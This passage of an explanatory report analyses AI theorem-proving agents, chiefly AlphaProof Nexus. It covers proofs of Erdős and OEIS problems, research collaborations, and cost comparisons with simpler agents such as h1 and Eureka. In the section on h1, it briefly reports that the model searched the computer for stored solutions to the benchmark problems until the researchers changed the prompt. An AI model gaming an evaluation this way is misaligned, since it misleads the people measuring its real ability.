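1. **The estimate is accurate enough.** The agent used complex roots of unity, a standard tool for counting by remainders, to show that the total error is at most 2n × 2^(n/2). This is tiny compared with the count itself, which is roughly 2^(n+1)/n.
2. **The estimate matches the formula.** A known identity turns the estimate into the sum of (2^j − 1)/j for j from 1 to n. The agent compared how much this sum and the conjectured formula each increase from one value of n to the next. The discrepancies add up to something on the order of 2^n/n^7, which is smaller than the last term in the formula.

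Most of this is careful routine work. The creative step was finding the formula, and a person had already done that.

The second proof settles a 2018 conjecture about sequence A228143, whose terms are determinants of certain square tables of numbers. The first terms are 1, 48 and 161,856. Dividing them by 1, 3, 9 and so on gives the coefficients of the power series 1 + 16x + 17,984x² + .... The conjecture is that the eighth root of this series has only whole-number coefficients.

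The agent showed that every coefficient after the first is a multiple of 16. When the entries in each table are divided by 3 and by 4, the remainders follow simple patterns. Adding or subtracting the first row therefore makes all the other rows divisible by 3, and a similar step works for 4, so the determinants are divisible by high powers of both numbers. Any series that starts with 1 and continues with multiples of 16 has an eighth root with whole-number coefficients, which completes the proof.

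### Whether these were neglected easy problems

Bloom has criticised the use of the Erdős catalogue to measure progress in AI. In Bloom's view, many of the problems that AI has solved were obscure and forgotten until the website made them popular, and their solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Bloom names #90, #146 and #183 as notable exceptions. These were famous problems on which other mathematicians had written many papers. None of the seven problems from AlphaProof Nexus is among them.

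Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom started the catalogue in 2023 for personal use, because he found it hard to keep track of which Erdős problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. It was not meant to rank problems by difficulty, and a problem can stay open on such a list for decades because nobody has looked at it.

Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that mathematicians generally regard a batch of AI solutions from January 2026 as low-hanging fruit. An extreme example is Problem #397, which turned out to be a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad.

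The charge that these problems were forgotten fits some of the AlphaProof Nexus results better than others. Mathematicians had published papers on #12 and bounds for #125, so it is hard to call either forgotten. The difference variant of #138 has a two-paragraph proof and seems to have had less attention than the main question. The paper lists no earlier attempts at #152 or #741, so there is little evidence either way for those two.

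A short proof is also poor evidence that a problem was easy. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed may solve even a famously difficult problem. The best test is how hard people had tried to solve the problem beforehand, and by that test #12 is a real success even though its solution was close to the 1970 paper.

The agent's 2.5% solve rate gives some support to the sceptics. The Decoder compares it with Tao's earlier estimate that AI succeeds on 1 to 2% of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones. The comparison is loose because the 353 entries include parts and variants of the same problem, but both figures suggest that the systems were finding the few accessible problems in a large collection.

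The evidence of neglect is stronger for the OEIS conjectures, because 37% come from one proposer and 47% concern sequences without listed links or references. These figures from Adamczewski are only a rough guide. A paper may cite a sequence without discussing the conjecture about it, and people may have tried to prove a conjecture without leaving any record. The figures also cover all 492 conjectures, and nobody has published a breakdown for the 44 that the agent proved.

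Tsoukalas and colleagues accept that the two conjectures they present had probably received little attention. They argue that a proof is still useful because it guarantees that an expert's guess is right. For A051293, much of the work was finding the formula, and the agent could take over the tedious job of confirming it.

This is a reasonable case for the tool, but a weaker one for the importance of the results. A proof of the A051293 formula lets other mathematicians rely on it without repeating the calculation, and rules out the possibility that the pattern fails for large n. How useful that is depends on whether anyone wants to use the formula, and neither the paper nor the citation data shows much demand for it. The 44 proofs are better evidence that an agent can work through a backlog of plausible guesses than that it can answer questions mathematicians had struggled with. The results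 on Erdős problems #12 and #125 are the trial's strongest evidence that it can answer such questions.

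## Using the agent inside a research project

In the Erdős and OEIS trials, the agent worked through lists of ready-made Lean statements, and people reviewed the proofs it found. Tsoukalas and colleagues also used the full agent in research projects in five fields. In these projects, mathematicians chose each question, sometimes changed it halfway through, and worked on the results afterwards. Outsiders have already extended one of these results and surpassed another.

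### Finding a step schedule and its proof together

The optimization project was about min-max problems, in which one player chooses x to minimize a quantity L(x, y) and the other chooses y to maximize it. In the convex-concave case, L is bowl-shaped or flat in x and dome-shaped or flat in y. The goal is to find a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The gradient, which collects the slopes of L in every direction, is zero there, so its size measures an algorithm's progress.

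The obvious algorithm is gradient descent-ascent, in which x moves downhill and y moves uphill at each step. It fails even on L = xy, which has its saddle point at (0, 0). With step size α, every step multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1 + α², so (x, y) spirals outwards. If α is 0.1, the squared distance is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps.

The anchored version adds a pull back towards the starting point (x₀, y₀):

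```
x_next = x − α × (slope of L in x) + β × (x₀ − x)
y_next = y + α × (slope of L in y) + β × (y₀ − y)
```

Both α and β shrink as the step number t grows, according to a rule called the schedule. In 2019 Ernest Ryu, Kun Yuan and Wotao Yin proved that the squared size of the gradient falls at least as fast as 1/t^(2−2p), up to a constant factor, for any p strictly between 1/2 and 1. For p = 0.6 the rate is 1/t^0.8, so making the bound 100 times smaller takes about 316 times as many steps, compared with 100 times as many at a rate of 1/t. Their proof did not cover p = 1/2, which would give a rate of 1/t, so nobody knew whether the algorithm could reach that rate. The agent proved that it can, as Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026) report in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*.

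The team marked the schedule in the Lean file as an editable value, so the agent could change α and β while it worked on the proof.

| Schedule | Step size α | Anchor pull β |
|---|---|---|
| Ryu, Yuan and Yin | (1 − p) / (t + 1)^p | (1 − p)γ / (t + 1) |
| The agent | 1 / (K√(t + γ)) | γ / (t + γ) |

Here K is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change between points, and γ is a constant of at least 2. The theorem specifies the rate that the schedule must achieve, so the agent could not succeed with a useless schedule. For example, setting α and β to zero would leave the players at the starting point, and the gradient would never shrink.

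The proof has three steps:

1. **The players stay within a fixed distance of the saddle point.** Their squared distance from it never exceeds 12 times its starting value. This follows if 18α²K² + 2β² ≤ 11β at every step, which means that the anchor's pull is strong enough to offset the error from taking steps of finite length. With the agent's schedule and γ = 2, the two sides are equal at t = 0, and the right side is larger from then on.
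2. **Their moves get shorter.** The distance they cover in step t is at most a constant divided by t + γ.
3. **The gradient is therefore small.** Rearranging the update rule gives the gradient as (distance moved)/α plus (β/α) × (distance from the start), with directions taken into account. The distance moved shrinks like 1/t and α like 1/√t, so the first part shrinks like 1/√t. The second part does too, because β/α shrinks like 1/√t and the distance from the start is bounded. Squaring gives 1/t.

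The inequality in the first step relates α² to β, which shows why it helped to search for the schedule and the proof together. If the schedule had been chosen beforehand, it could have missed the inequality by only a constant factor, and this argument would have failed.

The agent's schedule, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call novel, is close to the 2019 one. With p = 1/2, the 2019 formulas also give an α that shrinks like 1/√t and a β that shrinks like 1/t. The agent changed the constants, and its α requires the user to know K. The larger advance is probably the proof, which works directly with the individual steps, whereas the 2019 proof approximated them by a continuous motion.

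The team released the result in April 2026, before it had named the system. Humans wrote the prose version of the proof with help from Gemini. For two inequalities, this version gives an argument only for large t and refers readers to the Lean file for the rest.

The same month, Cai and Zheng's *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (2026) extended the theorem to problems with constraints, such as games in which x and y are lists of probabilities that must add up to 1. Ryu, Yuan and Yin had suggested this extension in 2019. Cai and Zheng kept the agent's schedule and its three steps, and handled the constraints with a technique from their earlier work. They also gave a short derivation of the two inequalities for every t, so readers can follow them without the Lean file.

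Cai and Zheng point out that faster methods already exist. Algorithms that combine anchoring with a look-ahead step shrink the squared gradient at a rate of 1/t², the best possible. Surina and colleagues argue for plain anchoring because it needs only one gradient per step and is more stable when the gradients are noisy. But their theorem assumes exact gradients, so it does not establish the 1/t rate with noisy gradients.

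### Green's problem 57

The mathematician Ben Green keeps a well-known list of 100 open problems. Problem 57 is to determine whether two spaces of functions, defined in slightly different ways, are the same. The functions in both spaces assign a complex number to each element of an Abelian group (a set with addition and subtraction that follow the usual rules).

The agent first solved a version in which the functions take only real values. When the team contacted Green, he replied that he had intended the complex case, which the agent could not immediately prove.

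A numerical search then suggested a counterexample in the group Z/3Z, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 with addition that wraps around after 2. A function on this group is a list of three complex numbers. The search also produced a separating functional, a linear test that can tell the two spaces apart. Roughly, the test is a weighted sum of the three values, and if that sum can get larger in one space than in the other, the spaces must be different.

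The search used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds its numbers, so the apparent gap could have been a rounding error. The team stated in Lean that this counterexample works, and the agent proved the statement, so the answer to Green's question is no.

This exchange had at least four stages, and only the two proofs are clearly the agent's work. Green supplied the right reading of the problem, and the team turned a numerical hint into a precise statement. The paper does not specify whether a person or a model ran the numerical search. The original task was to settle a claim about all Abelian groups, and the final task was to verify a single small example, so the work in between probably made the problem much easier.

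Moritz Firsching and Bogdan Georgiev announced a paper on the result, but it does not seem to have appeared yet.

### Log-concavity for two monomials

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the agent on eight problems in algebraic geometry, ranging from textbook exercises to research questions. Four were open, and the agent solved two of them. The paper describes only one of those two, a problem about counting monomials, which are products of variables such as x²y.

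Take two different monomials in x, y and z with the same total degree, for example x²y and yz². List every monomial that divides at least one of them, and sort the list by degree:

| Degree | Monomials | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | x, y, z | 3 |
| 2 | x², xy, yz, z² | 4 |
| 3 | x²y, yz² | 2 |

The counts 1, 3, 4, 2 form a pure O-sequence. It has codimension 3 because there are three variables, and type 2 because it starts from two monomials. Algebraists study these sequences because each one is also the Hilbert function of a certain algebra, meaning it gives the algebra's size in each degree.

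The agent proved that every pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2 is log-concave, meaning that the square of each term is at least the product of its two neighbours. For example, the sequence 1, 3, 4, 2 is log-concave, since 3² = 9 is at least 1 × 4, and 4² = 16 is at least 3 × 2. The sequence 1, 3, 4, 6 is not, because 4² = 16 is less than 3 × 6 = 18.

Boij, Migliore and colleagues (2010) had already proved a property weaker than log-concavity in *On the shape of a pure O-sequence*. They showed that these sequences are unimodal, meaning that they never rise again after they start to fall. Zanello (2022), in *Log-concavity of level Hilbert functions and pure O-sequences*, showed that type 1 sequences are log-concave, gave infinite families of higher type that are not, and named codimension 3, type 2 as the main case left open. *Log-concave Gorenstein sequences* (2022) also lists this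 case as unresolved. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that the question had been open for about fifteen years, which would date it to around the 2010 monograph.

The agent's proof begins by splitting the count in two. In the example, the divisors of x²y number 1, 2, 2, 1 by degree. The remaining monomials on the list are z, yz, z² and yz², which are all multiples of z. Dividing them by z leaves the divisors of yz, which number 1, 2, 1. Shifting these counts up by one degree and adding them to the first row gives the full sequence:

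```
1  2  2  1     divisors of x²y
0  1  2  1     divisors of yz, shifted
1  3  4  2     total
```

This always works, though the two monomials may need to be swapped first. The problem therefore reduces to adding two sequences that each come from a single monomial.

The next step examines how the differences between consecutive terms change. In the example the differences are 2, 1 and −2, so they change by −1 and then by −3. Log-concavity can fail only where this change is positive. The agent showed that each of the two sequences contributes at most 1 to the change, so the total is at most 2. That leaves the values 1 and 2 to rule out, which takes five cases and about four pages of inequalities. This kind of case analysis suits Lean because a human referee could easily miss a mistake in one of the cases.

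### Two theorems about graphs

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. Each vertex has a card that shows the graph with that vertex removed and the remaining vertices unlabelled. The graph reconstruction conjecture, one of the oldest open problems in combinatorics, is that the full set of cards determines any graph with at least three vertices.

In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026), a geometer by training, describes using AlphaEvolve to develop programs that had to rebuild a graph from its cards. The experiments on bipartite graphs, whose vertices fall into two groups with edges only between the groups, stored each graph as a table of 0s and 1s.

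Bérczi chose difficult test cases in advance and decided how to score partial success. Each problem in the paper took about ten runs of up to two days each, which let Bérczi revise the tests and scoring and close loopholes. Bérczi describes the scoring program as fixed mathematics because changing it would alter what the experiment means, whereas changes to the evolved code alter only the search.

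These experiments led to two conjectures about bipartite graphs and a proposed reconstruction algorithm. AlphaProof Nexus proved one of the conjectures, under much stronger assumptions than the general problem allows:

- The graph must stay connected when any one vertex is removed.
- The cards must show which group each vertex belongs to.
- No two vertices may have the same type, where a vertex's type consists of its number of neighbours and the numbers of neighbours that those neighbours have.

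The condition on types excludes every graph with any symmetry. In a ring of six vertices, for example, each vertex has two neighbours, and each of those neighbours also has two, so all six vertices have the same type.

The proof shows why this condition helps so much. Every edge is missing from exactly two of the n cards, so adding up the edges on all the cards and dividing by n − 2 gives the total number of edges. Subtracting the number of edges on one card from this total gives the number of neighbours of the missing vertex. Similar counting recovers the type of every vertex and the types of its neighbours. If all the types are different, each type identifies a single vertex, and the edges can be read off directly. The general conjecture is hard largely because the vertices can't be identified this way.

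The second theorem settles a conjecture generated in 1996 by the computer program Graffiti. A spanning tree of a connected graph keeps all the vertices but only enough edges to hold them together, and its leaves are the vertices with just one edge left. Each vertex has a largest group of neighbours in which no two are joined to each other. If these groups have an average size of a, the theorem guarantees a spanning tree with at least 2(a − 1) leaves. In the ring of six, every group has size 2, so the bound is 2. Removing any edge gives a path with exactly two leaves, so the bound can't be improved for that graph.

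The paper's main text describes the conjecture using a maximum over the vertices, but the proof in the supplement uses the average. The version with the maximum fails for a star with one centre and five outer vertices. Its largest group is 5, so the formula would require eight leaves, but the graph has only six vertices.

### Quantum optics

The physicist Mario Krenn wanted to know which entangled states of light a common type of experiment can produce. In a Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger (GHZ) state, N photons measured in a certain way all give the same result, out of D possible results. The experiments create photons in pairs, and an N-photon state appears when exactly one photon arrives in each of N paths.

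The question can be restated in terms of a graph whose vertices are paths and whose edges are sources of photon pairs. Each edge has a complex weight and a colour at each end, which stands for the result that photon would give. The two colours may differ. A perfect matching, which pairs up all the vertices, is one way for every path to receive a photon. The weight of a matching is the product of its edge weights, and the total for a colouring of the vertices is the sum of the weights of all the matchings that produce it. A GHZ state requires this total to be 1 for each of the D colourings that use a single colour, and 0 for every other colouring.

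Four vertices can be paired in exactly three ways: 12 and 34, 13 and 24, or 14 and 23. Giving each pairing its own colour produces a GHZ state with D = 3. A fourth colour would have to reuse one of the pairings, which creates unwanted mixtures of colours. These mixtures might still cancel because the weights can be negative or complex, so it is hard to prove that D = 4 is impossible.

Krenn and Xuemei Gu conjectured that D cannot exceed 3 for four photons, or 2 for any larger even number of photons. According to *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (2026), a counterexample would provide a design for a new experiment, while a proof would show a limit of this approach to building quantum states.

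In May 2026, Tsoukalas and colleagues reported that the agent had resolved cases with N = D = 4, 6 and 10. In November, Krenn, Firsching and colleagues published the full paper, *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (2026), which proves that no such graph exists for any even N ≥ 4 when D ≥ N. The agent's Lean theorem covers D = N for all these N, and the result extends to larger D because one can ignore the extra colours.

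The proof gives each colour at each vertex a coefficient, multiplies every total by the coefficients of its colours, and adds the results. If a graph produced the GHZ state, its sum would equal the target's. Every matching pairs the first vertex with one of N − 1 partners, so the graph's sum is zero if that vertex's coefficients satisfy N − 1 linear equations. With N colours, the vertex has N coefficients, and N − 1 of these equations in N unknowns always have a nonzero solution. The rest of the proof ensures that the target's sum is not also zero, which contradicts the two sums being equal.

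Krenn and colleagues list the results that place no restrictions on the graph:

| Date | Found by | Limit on D |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Earlier work using computer algebra | 3 for N = 4 |
| April 2026 | AlphaProof Nexus | N − 1 for N ≥ 4 |
| July 2026 | Kenta Kitamura, with GPT-5.6 Sol | N − 2 for N ≥ 6 |
| September 2026 | Rishi Rajasekaran, with Codex and Claude | 2 for N ≥ 6 |

The case N = D = 4 was therefore already settled when the agent proved it. The September result completes the proof of the conjecture and has been checked in Lean. The November paper still describes the range from D = 3 to D = N − 1 as open. By the time the agent's proof appeared in full, people working with commercial AI models had proved a stronger theorem.

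The November paper's remaining advantage is that people can understand its argument. Krenn and colleagues label the July and September proofs "not human-digested", meaning that nobody has yet turned them into arguments a mathematician can follow. They did this for their own proof and added a physical interpretation.

### Whether failed attempts helped

These projects show what the agent can do, but not how often it succeeds. The team reports how many problems it tried only for algebraic geometry. It also does not record how many hours the mathematicians spent choosing questions, correcting statements and rewriting proofs, so the amount of work the agent saved is unknown.

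Tsoukalas and colleagues also claim that their collaborators understood a problem better after reading the agent's attempts, even when the agent had failed. They say this is because Lean has already checked everything in a sketch except the gaps, so an expert can go straight to those.

The claim that collaborators found the agent's failed attempts useful is plausible, but it rests on testimony. The paper quotes none of them and does not say how many found the attempts useful. Bérczi is also one of the paper's authors. The only specific example is the algorithm for reconstructing bipartite graphs. The agent did not prove that the algorithm works, but its sketches led the team to simpler versions of the conjectures. A paper on that project was in preparation in May and does not seem to have been published.

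The claim also fits poorly with the team's own analysis of the failed Erdős attempts, where the top-rated sketches often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma. An expert who went straight to that lemma would still face the full difficulty of the original problem. Sketches from the collaborations may have been better, since the mathematicians could supply background and redirect the search, but nobody has published a comparison.

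Work by outsiders gives some evidence of how useful the finished proofs are. Cai and Zheng, who had no part in the project, built on the agent's argument and proved a new theorem within weeks.

Taylor, a mathematician who also had no part in it, describes using Lean with general-purpose language models. In February 2026 a collaborator, Jaume de Dios Pont, suggested that the models could now translate their papers into Lean, and within a month they had translated two. More than a dozen colleagues in their field have since checked their own papers.

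Taylor also uses Lean during a project to set up what the post calls "checkpoints". A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations usually has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has checked one part, the authors can take more risks with the others. This supports the idea that mathematicians benefit from not having to recheck earlier steps. But checkpoints are parts with complete proofs, so Taylor's experience with them provides little evidence about the value of failed attempts.

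Taylor also sees a drawback to giving an agent the formal work. Taylor thinks writing Lean by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, because the writer has to find the best way to state and prove it. Mathematicians who leave this to an agent may have to gain that understanding afterwards, as Krenn and colleagues did when they worked out what the agent's proof meant.

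## What a proof costs and how much machinery the agent needs

The cost of the computing is partly known, unlike the hours the mathematicians spent. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent, D, for their main trials because simpler agents were doing poorly on competition problems when they planned the work. After D solved nine Erdős entries, they ran three simpler agents on the same nine. Agent A has only a language model and the Lean compiler. B adds AlphaProof to A, C adds a shared pool of unfinished proofs to A, and D adds both.

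### Four agents on nine entries

Each run of C or D uses ten copies of the language model, and the team made ten runs on each entry. The copies in A and B never communicate, so the team ran 100 copies on each entry and divided them into ten groups of ten afterwards. A group succeeds if any of its copies finds a proof. The table gives the share of groups or runs that succeeded.

| Entry | A (basic) | B (AlphaProof) | C (shared pool) | D (both) |
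|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| 12(ii) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 26 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 125 | 10% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 138 (variant) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 152 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 10% |
| 741(i) | 100% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 741(ii) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 846 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Average | 88% | 89% | 69% | 80% |

The shared pool did not help on its own. C had a lower success rate than A on seven entries and a higher one on none. Adding AlphaProof to A made a small difference, and only on #125. D, which combines the two, did best on #125, the only entry where it succeeded more often than A.

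Each percentage comes from only ten tries, so some of these gaps could be luck. On #125, D succeeded five times and A once. If the two agents were equally good, D would still lead by at least that much about 7% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). On #152, A succeeded eight times and D once, and equally good agents would give A a lead at least that large only about 0.3% of the time. The evidence that the simple agent is better on #152 is therefore stronger than the evidence that the full agent is better on #125.

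D's successful runs were two to five times cheaper than those of A and B on #125 and #138, but D was about half as cost-efficient on the other problems. Elapsed time followed a broadly similar pattern.

All the agents needed a strong language model. The team ran 100 copies of A for up to 24 hours with each of two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and neither solved any of the nine problems. Giving Gemini 3.0 Flash access to AlphaProof didn't help. AlphaProof by itself also solved none, although it used about 64 hours per problem on Google's AI chips, more than twice what it typically used as part of an agent.

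### What counts as one attempt

Grouping raises A's success rate considerably. Suppose a single copy has a 20% chance of solving a problem. Ten independent copies all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the group succeeds about 89% of the time. Reversing the calculation suggests that a single copy of A had roughly a 15% chance on #152 and about a 1% chance on #125.

Moalla and colleagues averaged A's published results over six of the entries (12(i), 12(ii), 26, 125, 138 and 152):

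| Copies of A in a group | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 76% |
| 10 | 82% |

A run of D averages 72% on the same entries. That is twice A's rate if each copy of A counts as an attempt, but lower than A's rate if ten copies together count as one. The second comparison is fairer because D also uses ten copies, but the best comparison is by cost.

All the copies in a group cost money until one of them finds a proof. If ten copies each cost $6 an hour and the first proof arrives after five hours, the group has cost $300, of which the successful copy accounts for only $30. Tsoukalas and colleagues count the cost of all the copies.

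### What "a few hundred dollars" leaves out

The team calculated each agent's cost from the tokens it used:

```
cost = new input   × input price
     + reused input × cached price
     + output      × output price
```

Providers charge much less for reused input, which is text the model has already processed, such as the earlier part of a session. Moalla and colleagues list Gemini 3.1 Pro at $2 per million tokens for new input, $0.20 for reused input and $12 for output, which includes the model's reasoning. At these prices, a turn with 100,000 reused tokens, 2,000 new input tokens and 3,000 output tokens costs 6 cents, compared with 24 cents without the discount.

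Google charges twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output when a prompt is longer than 200,000 tokens. Tsoukalas and colleagues applied the lower rate throughout, so their cost figures are too low for any sessions that grew beyond that length.

The published costs of B and D exclude AlphaProof, which used about 27.5 hours of chip time per problem, worth about $60. According to the team, including it would not change the comparison by more than the margin of error.

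A larger omission is the cost of failure. The published averages cover only the groups and runs that found a proof. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, the true cost per proof depends on how many runs it takes to get one:

| Entry | Groups of A per proof | Runs of D per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 10 | 2 |
| 152 | 1.25 | 10 |

Counting failed runs would therefore make D look even better on #125 and much worse on #152. A failed run may well cost more than a successful one, because it continues until it reaches a limit.

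Finally, the figure leaves out the 344 entries that D did not solve. The team has not published what it spent on them, but at $300 each, those searches would have cost about $103,000, or $11,500 for each solved entry. "A few hundred dollars" is a reasonable estimate for a problem the agent is already known to be able to solve, but someone starting with a list of open problems can expect to pay much more per proof.

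### The comparison covers only problems that D had solved

The comparison uses these nine entries because D solved them, so A could match the number D solved but not exceed it. The team did not run A on the other 344, so it is unknown whether A could solve any that D missed.

The results on #152 suggest that there may be such problems. D solved it in the main trial but in only one of the ten later runs, while A usually solves it. If D's chances were similar in the main trial, #152 could easily have ended up among the failures. Among problems on which D has a 10% chance, one search of the whole collection will on average miss nine for every one it solves.

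The nine successes therefore show that the simple agent was good enough for the problems the full agent happened to solve, but not that the full agent was the best choice for the main trial. A fair test would run both agents on the same random sample of open problems, with equal budgets.

### Simple agents on the OEIS conjectures

Adamczewski has since run simple agents on all 492 OEIS conjectures from the original trial. They work in a loop like A's, but also have a command line, Python and SageMath (mathematics software). In the main test, each agent could spend up to $50 per conjecture.

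| System | Share of the 492 solved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus (agent D) | 9% |

Claude Fable 5 had the best result on a random subset of 100 conjectures, solving 44% with a cap of $200. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43%.

The simple agents solved about three times as many conjectures as D, but not necessarily because they were simpler. Their models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, came out two and three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, which D uses. Access to extra software may also have helped, since an agent can use Python to look for a counterexample before trying to prove anything. One agent disproved a conjecture by Zhi-Wei Sun about the remainders of the numbers 2^k − k with the counterexample n = 550,172, which is too large to find by hand.

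Mistranslated statements can also inflate the score. One conjecture is that a sequence matches another in a published figure. The Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof was immediate and cost $3.

Adamczewski's tests of extra machinery are more informative because they keep the model fixed. One version of the agent could search 476,000 mathematics papers. Another could delegate work to other agents, store notes and keep a to-do list. Neither solved noticeably more of the 100 conjectures. A sample of 100 is too small to rule out a gain of a few percentage points, and the literature may contain little that helps with conjectures few people have studied.

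The average cost of a solved conjecture was $6 to $10, depending on the model. The AlphaProof Nexus team told Adamczewski that its solved problems cost roughly $10 on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few. These averages leave out failures. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 conjectures and failed on 345, usually because it reached the $50 cap. If the 345 failures cost $50 each, the average rises from the reported $10 to about $127 per solved conjecture.

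Spending more helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures solved by roughly ten percentage points. If that continued, going from $200 to $2,000 per conjecture would solve about 49 more of the 492, for around $9,000 each.

### The same model in a different simple agent

Moalla and colleagues tested their agent, h1, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that AlphaProof Nexus uses. Using the same model makes their study a better test of the harness (the tools, prompts and control loop around a model).

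Like A, h1 has one copy of the model edit a Lean file and read the compiler's errors. It also has tools for searching Mathlib, looking up definitions and trying out pieces of Lean without changing the main file. When a session ends without an accepted proof, another call to a language model summarizes what was tried and proved. The next session starts with the current file and this summary.

The researchers made 16 attempts on each of the six entries in the table of group sizes above. Their main comparison covers the five that every system solved at least once:

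| System | Success rate | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| A, groups of three | 75.4% | $191 |
| D, one run | 76% | $317, plus AlphaProof |

The missing entry, #125, is D's best result relative to A. All 16 of h1's attempts on it ended when Lean took too long to respond and h1 could not recover. Moalla and colleagues attribute this to h1's connection to Lean, but the user still gets no proof. With #125 included, a single attempt with h1 succeeds 69% of the time, compared with 72% for D. Groups of three attempts with h1 reach 80%.

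h1 may have had a small advantage from preparation. The researchers noticed that the model was searching the computer for stored solutions to these problems, and changed the prompt to discourage it. They also had to reconstruct the starting files from the published proofs. Neither seems likely to explain a cost difference of more than half, so the result is good evidence that D's extra machinery is unnecessary for most of these problems.

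The researchers used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol for the 236 open statements from Formal Conjectures, and h1 settled eight of them. One result is that the van der Waerden number W(k) grows faster than 2^k, which answers a different question about #138 from the one AlphaProof Nexus answered. Another is that a certain highly entangled quantum state of nine ten-level particles exists. Three of the others are OEIS conjectures.

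### What a simple agent still needs

Many published comparisons make elaborate systems look better than they are by testing them against weak simple agents. Goedel-Architect, for example, divides a theorem into lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. Given 32 attempts per problem, the simple agent in its comparison solved 54.5% of a sample from PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate competition. With the same model, h1 solved 89% of the full set with one attempt per problem.

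The two simple agents differ mainly in how well they let the model work with Lean. Moalla and colleagues found a similar gap when they ran AxProverBase, another simple agent, on 100 PutnamBench problems. With Gemini 3 Flash and a budget of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 and h1 solved 69.

AxProverBase rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors, while h1 changes only the part that needs fixing. On one problem, AxProverBase spent $20 and compiled 287 versions without success. In 175 of them, the first error was an attempt to load a nonexistent library file. h1 can't make this mistake because it loads all of Mathlib automatically. It solved the same problem for 15 cents.

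The search and testing tools also matter, though no single one is essential. h1 solved 49 of the 100 PutnamBench problems without any of them and 69 with all of them. Adding back any one search tool, or the space for trying out code, recovered most of the difference.

h1 also decides when to stop, instead of leaving this to the model. The researchers compared it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral exam. With Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code solved 63. It solved 73 with h1's prompt and Lean tools, and h1 itself solved 83. In one run Claude Code submitted the same unchanged file 170 times, whereas h1 responded to each rejection on that problem by editing its proof, and eventually solved it.

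These experiments also provide the test of fresh starts that earlier work on context rot lacked. Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns the model could take before h1 summarized its progress and cleared the session:

| Turns per session | PutnamBench problems solved (of 100) | FATE-X problems solved (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

A very short session throws away useful context and loses the discount on reused input. A very long one costs little per turn but is less productive. Sessions of moderate length gave the best results, which supports using fresh starts in agents like A.

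Both Adamczewski and Moalla and colleagues connect their results to the "bitter lesson", Richard Sutton's argument that general methods able to use more computing power eventually beat methods built around human knowledge of a field. On this view, researchers should give a model good tools and let it decide how to prove the theorem. But h1's tools, prompts and error handling took careful design. The results support putting that effort into the model's connection to Lean before designing a search strategy.

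### How cheap routine proofs have become

*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model that anyone can download. The service proved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems at an average of 17 cents each, including failed attempts. Reported costs for other systems that solved at least 99% of the problems ranged from $3.52 to $74 per problem, except for one that matched Eureka's 17 cents at DeepSeek's earlier prices.

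Most of the saving probably comes from cheaper tokens. With GPT-5.5, h1 also solved 670 problems, but at $9.17 each, about 55 times as much as with DeepSeek. GPT-5.5's output costs $30 per million tokens, 50 times the 60 cents that Ganguly and colleagues use for DeepSeek. Their average of 17 cents per problem is an estimate, since they ran DeepSeek on a university's computers and priced its tokens at DeepSeek's off-peak rates. It would rise to 45 cents if reused input cost ten times as much.

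Eureka spent $307 on 2,012 tasks from eight benchmarks and solved 94% of them. The runs that produced a proof accounted for 58% of the spending. Another 15% went to earlier, failed attempts at tasks it later solved, and 27% went to the 116 tasks it never solved. Failures would take a much larger share of the spending on open problems, where most attempts fail.

Another reason these prices don't carry over to open problems is that Ganguly and colleagues tell the agent that each statement is provable, which is a safe assumption for nearly all benchmark problems. On an open problem, the agent may spend its whole budget trying to prove something false. A system that can solve a typical competition problem for less than a dollar may still need hundreds of dollars for an accessible Erdős problem, and may never solve a harder one.

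### When to extend, repeat or add machinery

For most problems, the evidence supports starting with one long attempt by a strong model in a simple agent. On the five Erdős entries, one attempt with h1 succeeded 82.5% of the time at an average cost of $138, including failures. With groups of three, it cost $202 to match or exceed that rate. Eureka's results also support continuing from saved work. Its first attempt failed on 217 of the tasks it eventually solved, and a single restart from the partial proof solved 73% of these.

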